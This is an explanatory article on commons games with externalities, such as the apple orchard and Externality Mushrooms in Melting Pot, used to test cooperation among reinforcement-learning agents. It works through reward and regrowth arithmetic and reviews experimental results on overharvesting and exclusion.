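# Commons Games with Externalities as Tests of Cooperation Between Learning Agents

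## What is a commons game with externalities, and what is it meant to test?

A commons game is a simulated world, usually a small two-dimensional grid, in which several players collect a resource that none of them owns. What one player collects affects how much the others can get, now or later, but that effect isn't counted in the player's own score. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment, use these games to test whether the programs learn to hold back. The best-known example is an orchard where apples stop growing back in a patch once the players have stripped it. A less studied example is Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game in which some mushrooms reward only the player who eats them and others reward the group. Both belong to Melting Pot, the suite of test games that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues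 at DeepMind presented in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021).

An externality is an effect that one player's action has on other players' rewards or opportunities but that isn't reflected in the player's own reward. A factory owner who empties waste into a river avoids paying to treat it, while the people downstream get dirty water. Similarly, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* that whoever picks an apple in the orchard keeps all of its value, while everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth. Externalities can also benefit others, as when one household cleans the river for every household on it.

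In *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), a Nobel lecture, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom sorted goods by how much one person's use leaves for others and by how hard it is to keep people out. Common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater basins, are hard to keep people out of, and each fish or litre taken leaves less for everyone else. Public goods, such as fire protection and weather forecasts, are just as hard to keep people from using, but one household's use leaves no less for its neighbours. Because people benefit whether or not they pay, public goods tend to be in short supply.

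A social dilemma is a situation where each person can gain by acting selfishly, but everyone is worse off if all of them do so than if none do. Suppose five people each have a dollar and can put it into a common fund, which an experimenter triples and splits evenly. Each person gets back only sixty cents of the dollar they put in, so they end up with more money by keeping it, whatever the others do. But if everyone keeps their dollar, each person leaves with one dollar, whereas each would have left with three if everyone had contributed.

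*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gives the classic version for a common-pool resource. A herdsman who adds an animal to an open pasture keeps the proceeds, which Hardin puts at nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so the one who adds the animal bears only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

Read literally, those numbers don't quite give a tragedy, because a gain of 1 and a total loss of 1 cancel out. If an extra animal earns its owner *b* and does total damage *c*, which *N* herdsmen bear equally, then adding it benefits the owner when *c*/*N* < *b* and hurts the group when *c* > *b*. The dilemma arises when both are true, which means *b* < *c* < *Nb*. With five herdsmen, the damage must be between one and five times what the animal earns, and this range widens as the group grows.

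### Taking too much and giving too little

A group can ruin a shared resource by taking too much out of it or by putting too little in. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues built one game for each failure in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). In Harvest, players pick apples in an orchard, and a cooperative player has to leave some of the available apples unpicked. In Cleanup, waste builds up in an aquifer and slows the growth of apples until it stops, so somebody has to leave the orchard and clean while the others eat. Hardin had already described pollution as the commons problem in reverse, since people put something into the commons that should have stayed out.

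Harvest and Cleanup test different behaviour, although for a fully rational player they are nearly the same problem with the sign flipped. For example, a player that stands still for the whole game is a model conserver in Harvest but a pure free rider in Cleanup.

Willis and colleagues group Externality Mushrooms with Cleanup, as a problem of under-provision, even though its players forage. The concern is which mushrooms the players eat, more than how many. Restraint generally means passing up a reward available now so that the shared stock or the other players do better. In this game, it means walking past a mushroom that rewards the eater to reach one that rewards the group.

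### From the pasture to the laboratory

Hardin concluded that freedom in a commons ruins everyone, and saw two ways out, private property or coercion that the people affected agree to. Ostrom's life work was largely a reply to this. Hardin's herdsmen never talk to each other or make a rule, but real users of a commons often do both. Ostrom and colleagues went through hundreds of published case studies and coded the ones with enough detail. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. Published cases are not a random sample, so these figures are weak evidence of how often groups succeed in general, but they do show that ruin is not inevitable. Hardin later narrowed the claim in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, writing that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin.

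Ostrom also studied the problem in the laboratory. In the first experiments, eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less per token the more the group put in. Game theory predicted that the group would put 64 tokens into the shared resource, the Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing only their own investment. The group would have earned the most by putting in 36. Players who could not communicate put in even more than 64. When players could talk face to face, they did much better, although their promises were not binding. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned 90 percent of the best possible return.

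Those players made one decision per round, which was how much to take. A fisher also has to decide where and when to fish, while the stock moves and regrows. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Ostrom and two others added choices of place and time by using something close to a video game. Five people steered figures around a 29-by-29 grid and picked up tokens worth two cents each. New tokens appeared faster where there were more tokens nearby. Each period began with 210 tokens and lasted four minutes. A group that took everything immediately would collect little more than the initial 210, whereas a group that kept the grid about half full and cleared it only at the end could expect up to 665.

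Groups that started with no way to talk or punish each other emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, leaving nothing to harvest for the rest of the period. They emptied it even faster in the second and third periods. Letting people send text messages beforehand raised earnings, and groups that started with messages kept most of the gain after the messages stopped. Letting people pay to fine each other, without messages, did not raise the harvest.

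The apple orchard game derives directly from Janssen's. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used a very similar design with learning programs in place of people, partly because such a game is too complicated for the standard tools of game theory to predict the outcome. Their agents cannot bargain, make promises or appeal to an official, so their situation is close to the silent condition in which Janssen's human players failed.

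### Agents that learn in a shared world

A reinforcement learning agent starts by moving more or less at random. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy determines how it acts on what it has observed, and a learning rule adjusts that policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In these games the observation is typically a small window of coloured squares around the agent, and the actions include stepping forward, turning left, standing still and firing a beam at another player. Nobody gives the agents the rules, so they can only discover by playing that apples grow back, or fail to.

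A self-interested learner is an agent that learns only from its own reward. When several of them share a world, each one's behaviour is part of the others' environment, so that environment changes as they learn. Behaviour that led to high reward early in training can stop doing so later because the other agents have changed.

The formal name for such a world is a Markov game. It has a set of states (where everyone stands, which apples are ripe), a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state from the current state and everyone's actions. Each player has its own reward, and in a partially observable game each also has its own limited view of the state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions, and not on how the game got there. Player *i* looks for a policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

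$$V^i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r^i(s_t,a_t^1,\ldots,a_t^N)\Big],\qquad s_{t+1}\sim\mathcal{T}(s_t,a_t^1,\ldots,a_t^N)$$

This is the expected sum over time of player *i*'s rewards *r* alone, with later rewards counting for less because the discount factor γ is below 1. In a commons game, the externality arises through the transition rule 𝒯, because player *i*'s action helps determine the next state, from which everyone has to collect.

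### Why not just use the Prisoner's Dilemma?

For decades the standard model of a social dilemma was a matrix game, in which two players each choose once between "cooperate" and "defect" and a small table lists their payoffs. In a typical Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Players have two reasons to defect, greed (4 beats 3 if the partner cooperates) and fear (1 beats 0 if the partner defects). In Chicken they defect only out of greed, and in the Stag Hunt only out of fear that the partner will defect.

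Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that the payoff table leaves out too much. Real dilemmas unfold over time. Cooperation is a matter of degree and describes a whole course of behaviour, not a single move. People choose with partial information, and can often see what others are starting to do before committing themselves. A player in an orchard has to learn how to cooperate, and has to carry it out through hundreds of steps and turns.

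Leibo and colleagues called the richer version a sequential social dilemma. To test whether a game qualifies, a researcher chooses cooperative and defecting policies, plays them against each other for whole episodes, and checks whether the average scores, arranged in a two-by-two table, form a social dilemma. They applied this test to two games. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can use a beam to remove each other from the game temporarily, and defecting means using the beam often. In Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if both are close by when one catches the prey, and defecting means hunting alone.

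Gathering and Wolfpack could both yield Prisoner's Dilemma tables, so a matrix model would treat them as the same situation. But agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. This is probably because aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. This difference is probably the best argument for moving to grid worlds, because it could not have been predicted by changing the numbers in a payoff table.

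The method requires someone to decide which policies count as cooperative, so whether a game is a dilemma always depends on the two sets of policies chosen as well as on the game. Gathering is also not really a commons, because its apples return on a fixed timer however many the players take, so players cannot exhaust them. Perolat and colleagues added that possibility a few months later by making regrowth depend on how many apples remain nearby.

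### Harm now and harm later

The table becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so Hughes and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, which plots a player's reward for cooperating and for defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. The game is a dilemma if it meets three conditions. Everyone must do better when all cooperate than when all defect, and a cooperator must do better among cooperators than among defectors. Defecting must also earn more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when most do (greed), or both. Willis and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the group's total reward to rise whenever any one player switches to cooperation, whatever the others are doing.

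Hughes and colleagues also used the term "intertemporal" for dilemmas in which defecting is always the best policy over the next few steps but harms the group later. Harvest and Cleanup are intertemporal, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players get their payoffs as soon as they have chosen. In Harvest, the player that takes the last apple in a patch gets its reward immediately, but the group loses all the apples that would have grown there afterwards. The mushroom game has both immediate and delayed effects, because a mushroom that rewards the group does so when someone eats it, and what the players eat also affects what grows back.

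Delayed consequences are hard to learn from even when an agent is alone, because the learning rule has to connect a loss with something the agent did hundreds of steps earlier. This problem is called temporal credit assignment. Discounting adds to the difficulty. With a discount factor of 0.99, the default in both of the 2017 papers, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an apple now, and one 300 steps away for about 5 percent. So when agents strip an orchard, the same final score has at least two possible explanations. They may have learned, correctly, that holding back only leaves more for the others, or they may never have learned that eating causes scarcity.

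Experiments with these games test whether agents that learn only from their own rewards come to show restraint when they train together, and whether that restraint lasts when they play with unfamiliar agents. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) stress in *Melting Pot 2.0* that agents that have only played with each other can adapt so closely to one another's habits that they fail to cooperate with anyone else. Melting Pot therefore puts trained agents into games with players they have never met, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as the minority. Both cases matter because a maker of self-driving cars, for example, cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a handful among human drivers or most of the traffic.

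## How does the mushroom game work?

Five players move around a grid where mushrooms of four colours grow, and a mushroom's colour determines who benefits when somebody eats it. A red mushroom rewards only the player who eats it. A green one gives twice as much reward in total, split equally among all five players. A blue one gives three times as much as a red, all of it to the other four players. An orange one gives the eater a small penalty and destroys some of the red mushrooms on the map. The table below uses the figures in the Melting Pot 2.0 report by Agapiou and colleagues.

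| Mushroom | Reward to the eater | Reward to each other player | Total for the group | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | none |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | none |
| Orange | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | destroys each red with probability 0.25 |

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) names the colours after where the benefit goes. Red is "full internality zero externality", green is "half internality half externality" and blue is "zero internality full externality". These names are rough. The player who eats a green mushroom gets a fifth of the reward, not half. Eating a red mushroom also has an externality, because nobody else can then eat it. The paper also lists orange as having zero externality, although destroying the reds affects anyone who was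 about to eat them.

### The temptation to eat red

Suppose a player is standing between a red mushroom and a green one. If it eats the green one, it gets 0.4 instead of 1, a loss of 0.6, but the other four players get 0.4 each, or 1.6 in total, so the group gains 1 overall. If it eats a blue mushroom instead of a red one, it loses the full 1 and the other four get 3 between them.

Eating a green is like putting a dollar into the common fund, except that the experimenter doubles the money instead of tripling it. If *m* of the other four players eat a green and the rest eat a red, a player's reward from one round of eating is

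$$\text{eating red: } 1+0.4m \qquad\qquad \text{eating green: } 0.4(m+1)$$

An agent gets 0.6 more reward for eating a red mushroom than a green one, whatever the others do. Each agent gets 2 if all five eat green and 1 if all five eat red, but an agent that eats red while the other four eat green gets 2.6.

Eating a green mushroom fits the definition of a public good game in CORE Econ's economics textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, because the player who gives something up also shares in the benefit. Eating a blue mushroom doesn't quite fit, because the eater gets nothing back. Willis and colleagues describe it as altruism.

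The temptation to eat red also depends on the number of players. Willis and colleagues point out that the eater's share of a green is 2/*n* in a game with *n* players. A red gives its eater 1, so a lone player does better eating green. With two players, both colours give the eater the same reward, and red gives more only when there are three or more.

All of this describes eating a single mushroom. Whether the full game is a social dilemma also depends on which mushrooms grow back and how long eating takes.

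### A stock that shrinks and a benefit that everyone shares

The red mushrooms are a common-pool resource. The reward from a green mushroom is a public good, because all five players receive 0.4 wherever they are and whatever they have eaten.

Regrowth depends on which mushrooms the players eat. Eating a red makes only reds regrow, and too few to replace those eaten. Eating a green makes greens regrow and also reds, which any player can then pick. So a player who eats a green gives the others a share of the reward immediately and more food later. Willis and colleagues call this a public-goods game, which describes the rewards but not the stock of reds.

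New mushrooms appear only when players eat existing ones, and uneaten mushrooms eventually spoil and disappear. Leaving a mushroom uneaten therefore does nothing to maintain the stock, unlike leaving an apple unpicked in the orchard. If all five players stood still, the map would soon be almost empty, so players can show restraint only by choosing a different mushroom to eat.

Agapiou and colleagues don't count the game as an intertemporal dilemma, because a selfish or generous act affects the other players immediately. That is true of the rewards, but the effect on the supply of mushrooms comes later. They write that if players ate only red mushrooms, the mushrooms would run out and no one could earn further rewards.

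### Three versions of the rules

Three published accounts of the game differ on several rules. Two are the DeepMind papers. In the third, *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a version they rebuilt to run on graphics chips, as part of a suite that trains agents at least 50 times faster than the original software. All three versions have five players and the same rewards for red, green and blue mushrooms. They differ in digestion (how many steps a player freezes after eating), spoiling (how many steps pass before an uneaten mushroom disappears), regrowth and the orange mushroom.

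| Rule | Agapiou and colleagues | Madhushani and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digestion: red, green, blue | 0, 5, 10 steps | 0, 10, 15 steps | 10, 15, 20 steps |
| Digestion: orange | not stated | 15 steps | not stated |
| Spoiling: red, green, blue | 75, 100, 200 steps | 200, 100, 75 steps | not stated |
| Spoiling: orange | not stated | never | not stated |
| New reds | chance of 0.25 after any meal | 3 spores at 0.25 each after a red, green or blue | chance of 0.25 after any meal |
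| New greens | chance of 0.4 after a green or blue | 3 spores at 0.4 each after a green or blue | chance of 0.4 after a green or blue |
| New blues | chance of 0.6 after a blue | 1 spore at 0.6 after a blue | chance of 0.6 after a blue |
| New oranges | certain after an orange | 1 spore, certain, after an orange | certain after an orange |
| Eating an orange | −0.1 to the eater, may destroy reds | −0.1 to the eater, may destroy reds | −0.2 to every player |

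The first two columns should match, because Madhushani and colleagues say they used the Melting Pot 2.0 game without modification, and four of them also co-wrote the Melting Pot 2.0 report. The two lists of spoiling times contain the same three numbers in opposite order, so one list was probably reversed by mistake. The difference in digestion times is harder to explain as a mistake of this kind.

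Madhushani and colleagues also word the rewards differently, writing that a blue gives a total of 3/4, which the other players divide equally. They almost certainly meant that 3/4 is each player's share, since that is what each of four players gets from a reward of 3, and a total of 3/4 would make a blue worth less than a red.

The most important disagreement is over spores. Two of the accounts give only a probability of regrowth, which a reader could take to mean at most one new mushroom of each colour per meal. Madhushani and colleagues give three chances for reds and greens. With only one chance, players could not sustain the mushrooms, whatever they ate.

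### How fast the stock runs down

This simplified calculation ignores spoiling, assumes that every spore has room to grow, and uses averages where the game uses chance. Under the three-spore rule, any meal other than an orange releases three red spores, each with a 0.25 chance of growing, so it produces an average of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 new reds. A green or blue meal also produces 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 new greens, and a blue meal adds 0.6 new blues.

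| Meal | New reds | New greens | New blues | Total new mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Green | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.95 |
| Blue | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.55 |

If everyone eats only reds, each meal removes one red and brings back three quarters of one. A map that starts with *R* reds then supports this many meals before the reds run out:

$$R\,(1+0.75+0.75^2+0.75^3+\dots)=\frac{R}{1-0.75}=4R$$

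For example, 20 reds would last for 80 meals, or 16 per player. If players walked five steps to reach each meal, the reds would be gone after about 80 steps of an episode that lasts at least 1,000.

Suppose a fraction *r* of all meals are red and the rest are green or blue. The number of reds changes by 0.75 − *r* per meal on average, so it holds steady or grows if at least a quarter of the meals are green or blue. The players can therefore eat three reds for every green indefinitely. Those four meals bring the group 5 units of reward, compared with 4 from four reds.

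Each green mushroom a player eats produces 1.2 more, so the number of greens rises slowly as players eat them. Willis and colleagues write that resources in this game are not limited as they are in the orchard, because harvesting mushrooms makes more appear. The arithmetic supports this claim when players eat greens but not when they eat reds.

The supply of blue mushrooms shrinks as players eat them, because each blue eaten is replaced by only 0.6 new blues on average, and eating other mushrooms produces none. Over a whole episode, players can therefore eat about two and a half times as many blues as they started with. While blues last, eating one does more to restock the map than eating any other mushroom.

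A quarter of the meals could be green because everyone eats an occasional green or because a few players eat little else. If all five players ate at the same pace and one of them ate only greens, a fifth of the meals would be green, slightly less than the quarter needed. The reds would still decline, but by 0.05 per meal instead of 0.25, so they would last for five times as many meals. If two players ate only greens, the reds would increase in number.

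With only one spore of each colour per meal, eating a red mushroom would produce an average of 0.25 new reds, eating a green 0.4 new greens and eating a blue 0.6 new blues, so no colour would replace itself. Eating a blue would produce 1.25 new mushrooms in total, more than the one eaten, but only 0.6 of them would be blue. The blues would therefore run out first or be left to spoil. Nothing would then replenish the greens, which would fall by 0.6 with each one eaten, and the reds would run out after them.

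Agapiou and colleagues say that players who prefer green mushrooms will eat enough of them to stop the mushrooms from running out. That is possible with three spores but not with one, which is a good reason to prefer the three-spore rule.

### What spoiling changes

Greens can come back only after somebody eats a green or a blue. If the players eat only reds for long enough, all the greens and blues will spoil, and the players then can't save the reds by changing what they eat. If the spoiling times apply to the mushrooms on the map at the start, uneaten blues would be the last to disappear under the first published list, after 200 steps. Under the second list, greens would be the last, after 100 steps. Either way, the players have to discover the value of greens early in the episode, while some are left.

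Spoiling also removes much of the greens' small surplus. If players eat only a fraction *q* of the new greens before they spoil, each green eaten leads to 1.2*q* further green meals, which is above 1 only when *q* is more than five sixths. So if nobody is eating blues, the greens will die out when more than about one in six spoils. Players could therefore sustain the diet described by the one-quarter threshold for reds only if they also find most of the greens in time.

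### What eating costs in time

Eating a green or blue mushroom also takes time, because a player can't move while it digests. In both DeepMind accounts, reds take no time to digest. While a player digests a green, the other four can collect the reds that eating it has just produced.

Suppose a player walks *k* steps to each mushroom and freezes for *d* steps after eating a green one. Ignoring regrowth, reds earn the group 1 unit every *k* steps and greens earn it 2 units every *k* + *d* steps. Greens therefore earn the group more per step only if the walk is longer than the freeze, which lasts 5 steps according to the Melting Pot 2.0 report and 10 according to Madhushani and colleagues.

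Suppose a player walks five steps between mushrooms and freezes for ten steps after eating a green one. If it eats only reds, it earns 0.2 per step. If it eats only greens, its meals earn about 0.03 per step for itself and about 0.13 for the whole group. So when mushrooms are close together, eating reds can be better even for the group until the reds start to run out. The released map is called Externality Mushrooms: Dense, so short walks may well be common. In that case, greens help mainly by keeping up the supply of mushrooms, more than through the extra reward they give immediately.

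The freeze also makes the one-quarter threshold harder to reach, because green-eaters eat fewer mushrooms. With the same walk and freeze, a red-eater eats three mushrooms in the time a green-eater eats one. In a group of two green-eaters and three red-eaters, only 2 of every 11 mushrooms eaten would be green, and the reds would decline. The group would need three green-eaters out of five to keep the reds going. With a five-step freeze, two green-eaters would be just enough.

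In the version by Guo and colleagues, reds take 10 steps to digest and greens take 15. The gap is five steps, as in the Melting Pot 2.0 report, but red-eaters now lose time too, so greens bring the group more reward per step however close together the mushrooms are. Reds still bring the eater more reward, but by a smaller factor. When the walk to each mushroom takes five steps, a player gets about 3.3 times as much reward per step from eating reds as from the greens it eats, compared with 5 times under the Melting Pot 2.0 digestion times and 7.5 times under those of Madhushani and colleagues. The map layout also differs, so scores from this version and the original aren't directly comparable.

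### What orange mushrooms are for

Nobody gains directly from eating an orange mushroom. Willis and colleagues call it a punishment mechanism because a player can accept a loss of 0.1 to destroy red mushrooms, which selfish players want. Each orange destroys a quarter of the reds on average, or 5 out of 20, so two in a row would leave about 56 percent of them and four would leave about 32 percent. Oranges always grow back, so players can keep using them.

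Eating an orange punishes indiscriminately. It removes food from everyone, including the player who eats it and any others who have been eating greens, whereas people in Janssen's experiments could pay to fine a particular person. Its best use may be to change what the others eat. If few reds remain, players have to eat greens and blues, which brings the reds back, but this only works if they switch before the greens spoil. If Madhushani and colleagues are right about digestion, the punisher also stands frozen for 15 steps, in addition to losing 0.1.

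Accounts differ on whether oranges can restart an exhausted map. Agapiou and colleagues write that reds can regrow after a player eats a mushroom of any colour. If that includes orange, players could eat oranges on an otherwise bare map until some reds appeared. Madhushani and colleagues list only red, green and blue mushrooms as producing reds when eaten. Their version better fits the Melting Pot 2.0 report's warning that exhausting the mushrooms prevents any future reward.

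In the version by Guo and colleagues, eating an orange mushroom lowers every player's reward by 0.2, including the eater's, for a total loss of 1. Their rules don't mention any destruction of red mushrooms, so eating an orange one no longer removes tempting food and only does harm.

### What the players can see

The players have to learn all of this without seeing the whole map. In most Melting Pot games, according to Guo and colleagues, a player sees a window of 11 by 11 squares. If it sees fewer red mushrooms nearby, the whole stock may be shrinking, or another player may just have passed through.

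The rewards are also hard to trace to their causes. A player receives 0.4 whenever anyone eats a green mushroom, even out of the player's sight, and 0.75 whenever someone else eats a blue one. A learning agent may be walking towards a red mushroom when such a reward arrives, and it has to learn over many episodes that walking there did not cause the reward.

Episode length varies too. Madhushani and colleagues describe episodes that run for at least 1,000 steps and then end with probability 0.2 at every further 100 steps, for an average of around 1,500. Willis and colleagues fixed the length at 2,000 steps. With a fixed ending, regrowth stops mattering at some point, and the players may as well eat every red they can reach. With a random ending, there is always a chance that the game will continue and they will need the mushrooms that a green would have brought back.

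## Do self-interested learners hold back when trained together?

In the apple orchard, agents that learn only from their own rewards hold back when they are alone or in small groups, but larger groups usually strip the trees. In the mushroom game, agents that start training in a group of five eat almost nothing but red mushrooms, while agents that start alone and gain companions one at a time learn to eat green ones.

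### The last apple in a patch

In Commons Harvest, Melting Pot's version of the orchard, seven players walk around a grid and get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. A picked apple can grow back, with a chance at each step that depends on how many apples remain within two squares. Agapiou and colleagues give the chance as 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and 0 with none. So if players pick every apple in an isolated patch, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode.

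Take a patch of five spots in the shape of a plus sign, where every spot is within two squares of every other.

| Apples left | Empty spots | Chance of regrowth at each | New apples per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.025 | 25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.025 | 50 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.005 | 15 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.001 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that somebody picks each new apple as soon as it appears, so the number left stays the same. The patch produces the most new apples when three are left on it. A player that always leaves three can collect about 50 apples in 1,000 steps, while a player that strips the patch gets 5.

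Suppose one apple is left, 1,000 steps remain, and a single player has the orchard to itself. If it picks the apple immediately, it gets 1 apple and no more grow. If it waits, a second apple takes about 250 steps to appear and a third about 67 more. From then on the player can pick one every 20 steps, or about 34 apples, and take the remaining three at the end, for a total of about 37. Even if nothing regrows, the player can pick the last apple just before the episode ends.

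With seven players, an equal share of those 37 apples is about 5.3. That is still much better than the 1 apple a player gets by picking the last one now, but only if nobody else picks it first. Suppose the six rivals together have a 1 in 50 chance of taking it at each step. It then has only about a 1 in 6 chance of producing another apple before one of them takes it, so leaving it is worth at most 5.3/6, or about 0.9 apples, and a selfish player should pick it. Agapiou and colleagues make the same argument without numbers: a lone agent has no reason to take the last apple until the episode is nearly over, whereas an agent with rivals may as well take it before they do.

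Discounting can make even a lone player strip the patch. With a discount factor of 0.99, the apples it would get by waiting are worth only about 0.8 of an apple now, so it should take the last one. This result depends heavily on the slowest regrowth rate, which is the chance of regrowth with one apple nearby. The documentation page *Commons Harvest*, for a port of the game's code, lists 0.001 only for the two maps with rooms, and 0.0025 for the open map. At 0.0025, waiting is worth about 1.5 apples, so the lone player should leave the last one. Waiting is also worth more in larger patches, because a single apple can reseed more empty spots.

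### What twelve learners did in 2017

Perolat and colleagues put twelve agents in an orchard of this kind and let each learn from its own rewards. Each agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each possible action. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Apples regrew faster than in Melting Pot, with a chance of 0.01 per step when one or two apples were nearby and 0.1 when there were more than four. Agents could also fire a "time-out beam", which removed anyone it hit from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gained or lost reward directly from a hit, but the target lost 25 steps of picking apples and the shooter lost time aiming.

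An agent's own score says little about what is happening to the group, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures of group behaviour. For *N* agents in an episode of *T* steps, where agent *i* collects a total reward of *R<sup>i</sup>*, they are averages over episodes of

$$U=\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T},\qquad E=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|R^i-R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i},\qquad S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i,\qquad P=\frac{NT-\text{agent-steps in time-out}}{T}$$

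Efficiency, *U*, is the group's reward per step. Equality, *E*, is 1 when everyone collects the same amount and falls to 1/*N* when one agent collects everything. Sustainability, *S*, is the average time at which agents pick their apples, and *t<sup>i</sup>* is the average for agent *i*. *S* is about 500 if they pick at a steady rate through 1,000 steps, and at most 200 if they take everything in the first 200. Peace, *P*, is the average number of agents in play. In a twelve-agent game of 1,000 steps, 40 hits would keep an average of one agent out of play, giving a peace score of 11.

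A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, and its returns rose steadily with training. The group of twelve went through three phases, the first of which Perolat and colleagues call naivety. In this phase, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents moved more or less at random and then gradually learned to head for places with many apples. The stock stayed healthy because they were not yet very good at picking. They also learned to stop using the beam because they gained nothing from it.

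The tragedy began when the agents became efficient enough to pick apples faster than they grew back. By about step 500 of an episode, the orchard was bare. Every agent earned less as a result, and at the worst point they collected fewer than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

From about episode 1,500, in a phase called maturity, efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels. The agents had learned to use the beam to stop rivals from taking apples when apples were scarce. They went on to use it even when apples were more plentiful, and peace fell steadily. Because several agents were in time-out at any moment, fewer were picking, and the apples had time to grow back.

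This recovery is poor evidence that the agents had learned restraint, because they preserved the apples largely by using the beam to reduce the number of pickers. When Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment without the beam, sustainability ended up considerably lower, and the agents often emptied the orchard before the episode ended.

### Keeping others out

The beam also allowed agents to claim territory. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use it. That agent learned to stay in a small part of the map, drive the others away and harvest sustainably. It collected more apples than the other eleven, who stripped the rest of the orchard. An agent with a territory leaves apples uneaten because it can expect to eat what grows there later. It has turned part of the commons into private property, as Hardin recommended, and faces much the same choice as the lone player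 with one patch.

The drawback was that rewards became more unequal the easier it was to keep others out. Perolat and colleagues found this by comparing maps where walls divided the orchard into regions with one entrance each, maps with more entrances, and a map without interior walls. On the single-entrance maps, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but the early leader stayed ahead if one region's apples were packed more closely and so grew back faster.

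Guarding a territory can preserve its apples but still be wasteful for the group. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent on the open map earned more by using the beam than by not using it, whatever the others did. But the average reward was highest when seven of the twelve agents did not use it. Selfish agents would therefore all use the beam and together earn less than they could have.

Melting Pot has two maps built around this possibility. In Commons Harvest: Closed, a single player can defend a room full of apples, while in Commons Harvest: Partnership a room has two entrances, so two players must defend it and trust each other not to overpick. Agapiou and colleagues describe the tests on these maps as if exclusion were the best solution, but note that taking turns could produce as many apples with less inequality. They have never seen agents learn to take turns without being told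 to.

The beam is weaker in Melting Pot than in the 2017 version of the game. It reaches only three squares and removes a player for four steps instead of 25, so an agent would have to hit a rival more than six times as often to keep it permanently out of play. A defender can still use the beam to send an intruder back to a starting point, which matters when there is a doorway to guard. But on the open map, agents are much less likely to save the apples just by keeping one another out of play.

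### More recent orchards

Recent experiments with other learning rules and maps have also ended in overharvesting. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained ten independent deep Q-network agents in an orchard with a time-out beam. Their average return peaked at about 67 apples each and then fell to about 50, while sustainability dropped from about 480 to 260. Neither measure recovered, so a beam does not guarantee the third phase that Perolat and colleagues saw. The orchard could have supported far more picking, since agents that were also rewarded for a good reputation collected over 110 apples each.

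*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) used seven agents and a harsher beam, which subtracted 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. When each agent could see only a 15-by-15 window, purely self-interested learners produced a total of 187 apples in 1,000 steps. The total was 646 for agents whose learning rule also gave weight to their estimates of how well the others were doing.

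Limited vision cannot fully explain the low harvest. In the main version of the experiment, every agent could see the entire map, yet the self-interested learners earned about half as much as the agents that gave weight to others. The agents that gave weight to others held back, picking their apples about four times later on average. Guo and colleagues found an even larger gap on their open map, where agents earned 67 with individual rewards and 420 with a common reward.

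### Adding players one at a time

These experiments leave it unclear whether the agents strip the orchard out of ignorance or self-interest. Willis and colleagues used a training method that helps separate the two. They started with one player and added others one at a time until the game was full. At each stage, the agents trained on only their own rewards for 9,000 episodes, or 18 million steps. They repeated the whole procedure five times, each from a different random starting point (seed).

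The agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning rule that limits how far each update can change an agent's behaviour. Each had its own neural network with a memory, so different agents could learn different roles. Willis and colleagues chose the PPO settings that worked best for a single player, because settings that earn a lot for one selfish player in a group could be bad for everyone else.

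The orchard produced its highest total return with one agent. With two, three or four, the agents preserved a good supply of apples in all five runs. With five, six or seven, the harvest collapsed because the agents quickly ate all the apples and nothing could regrow. Picking more brought an agent extra reward at first, but once the others did the same, everyone was worse off.

Willis and colleagues attribute the collapse to agents sharing the loss from overpicking. A lone agent bears all of the loss from slower regrowth, an agent in a group of four bears about a quarter, and an agent in a group of seven bears about a seventh.

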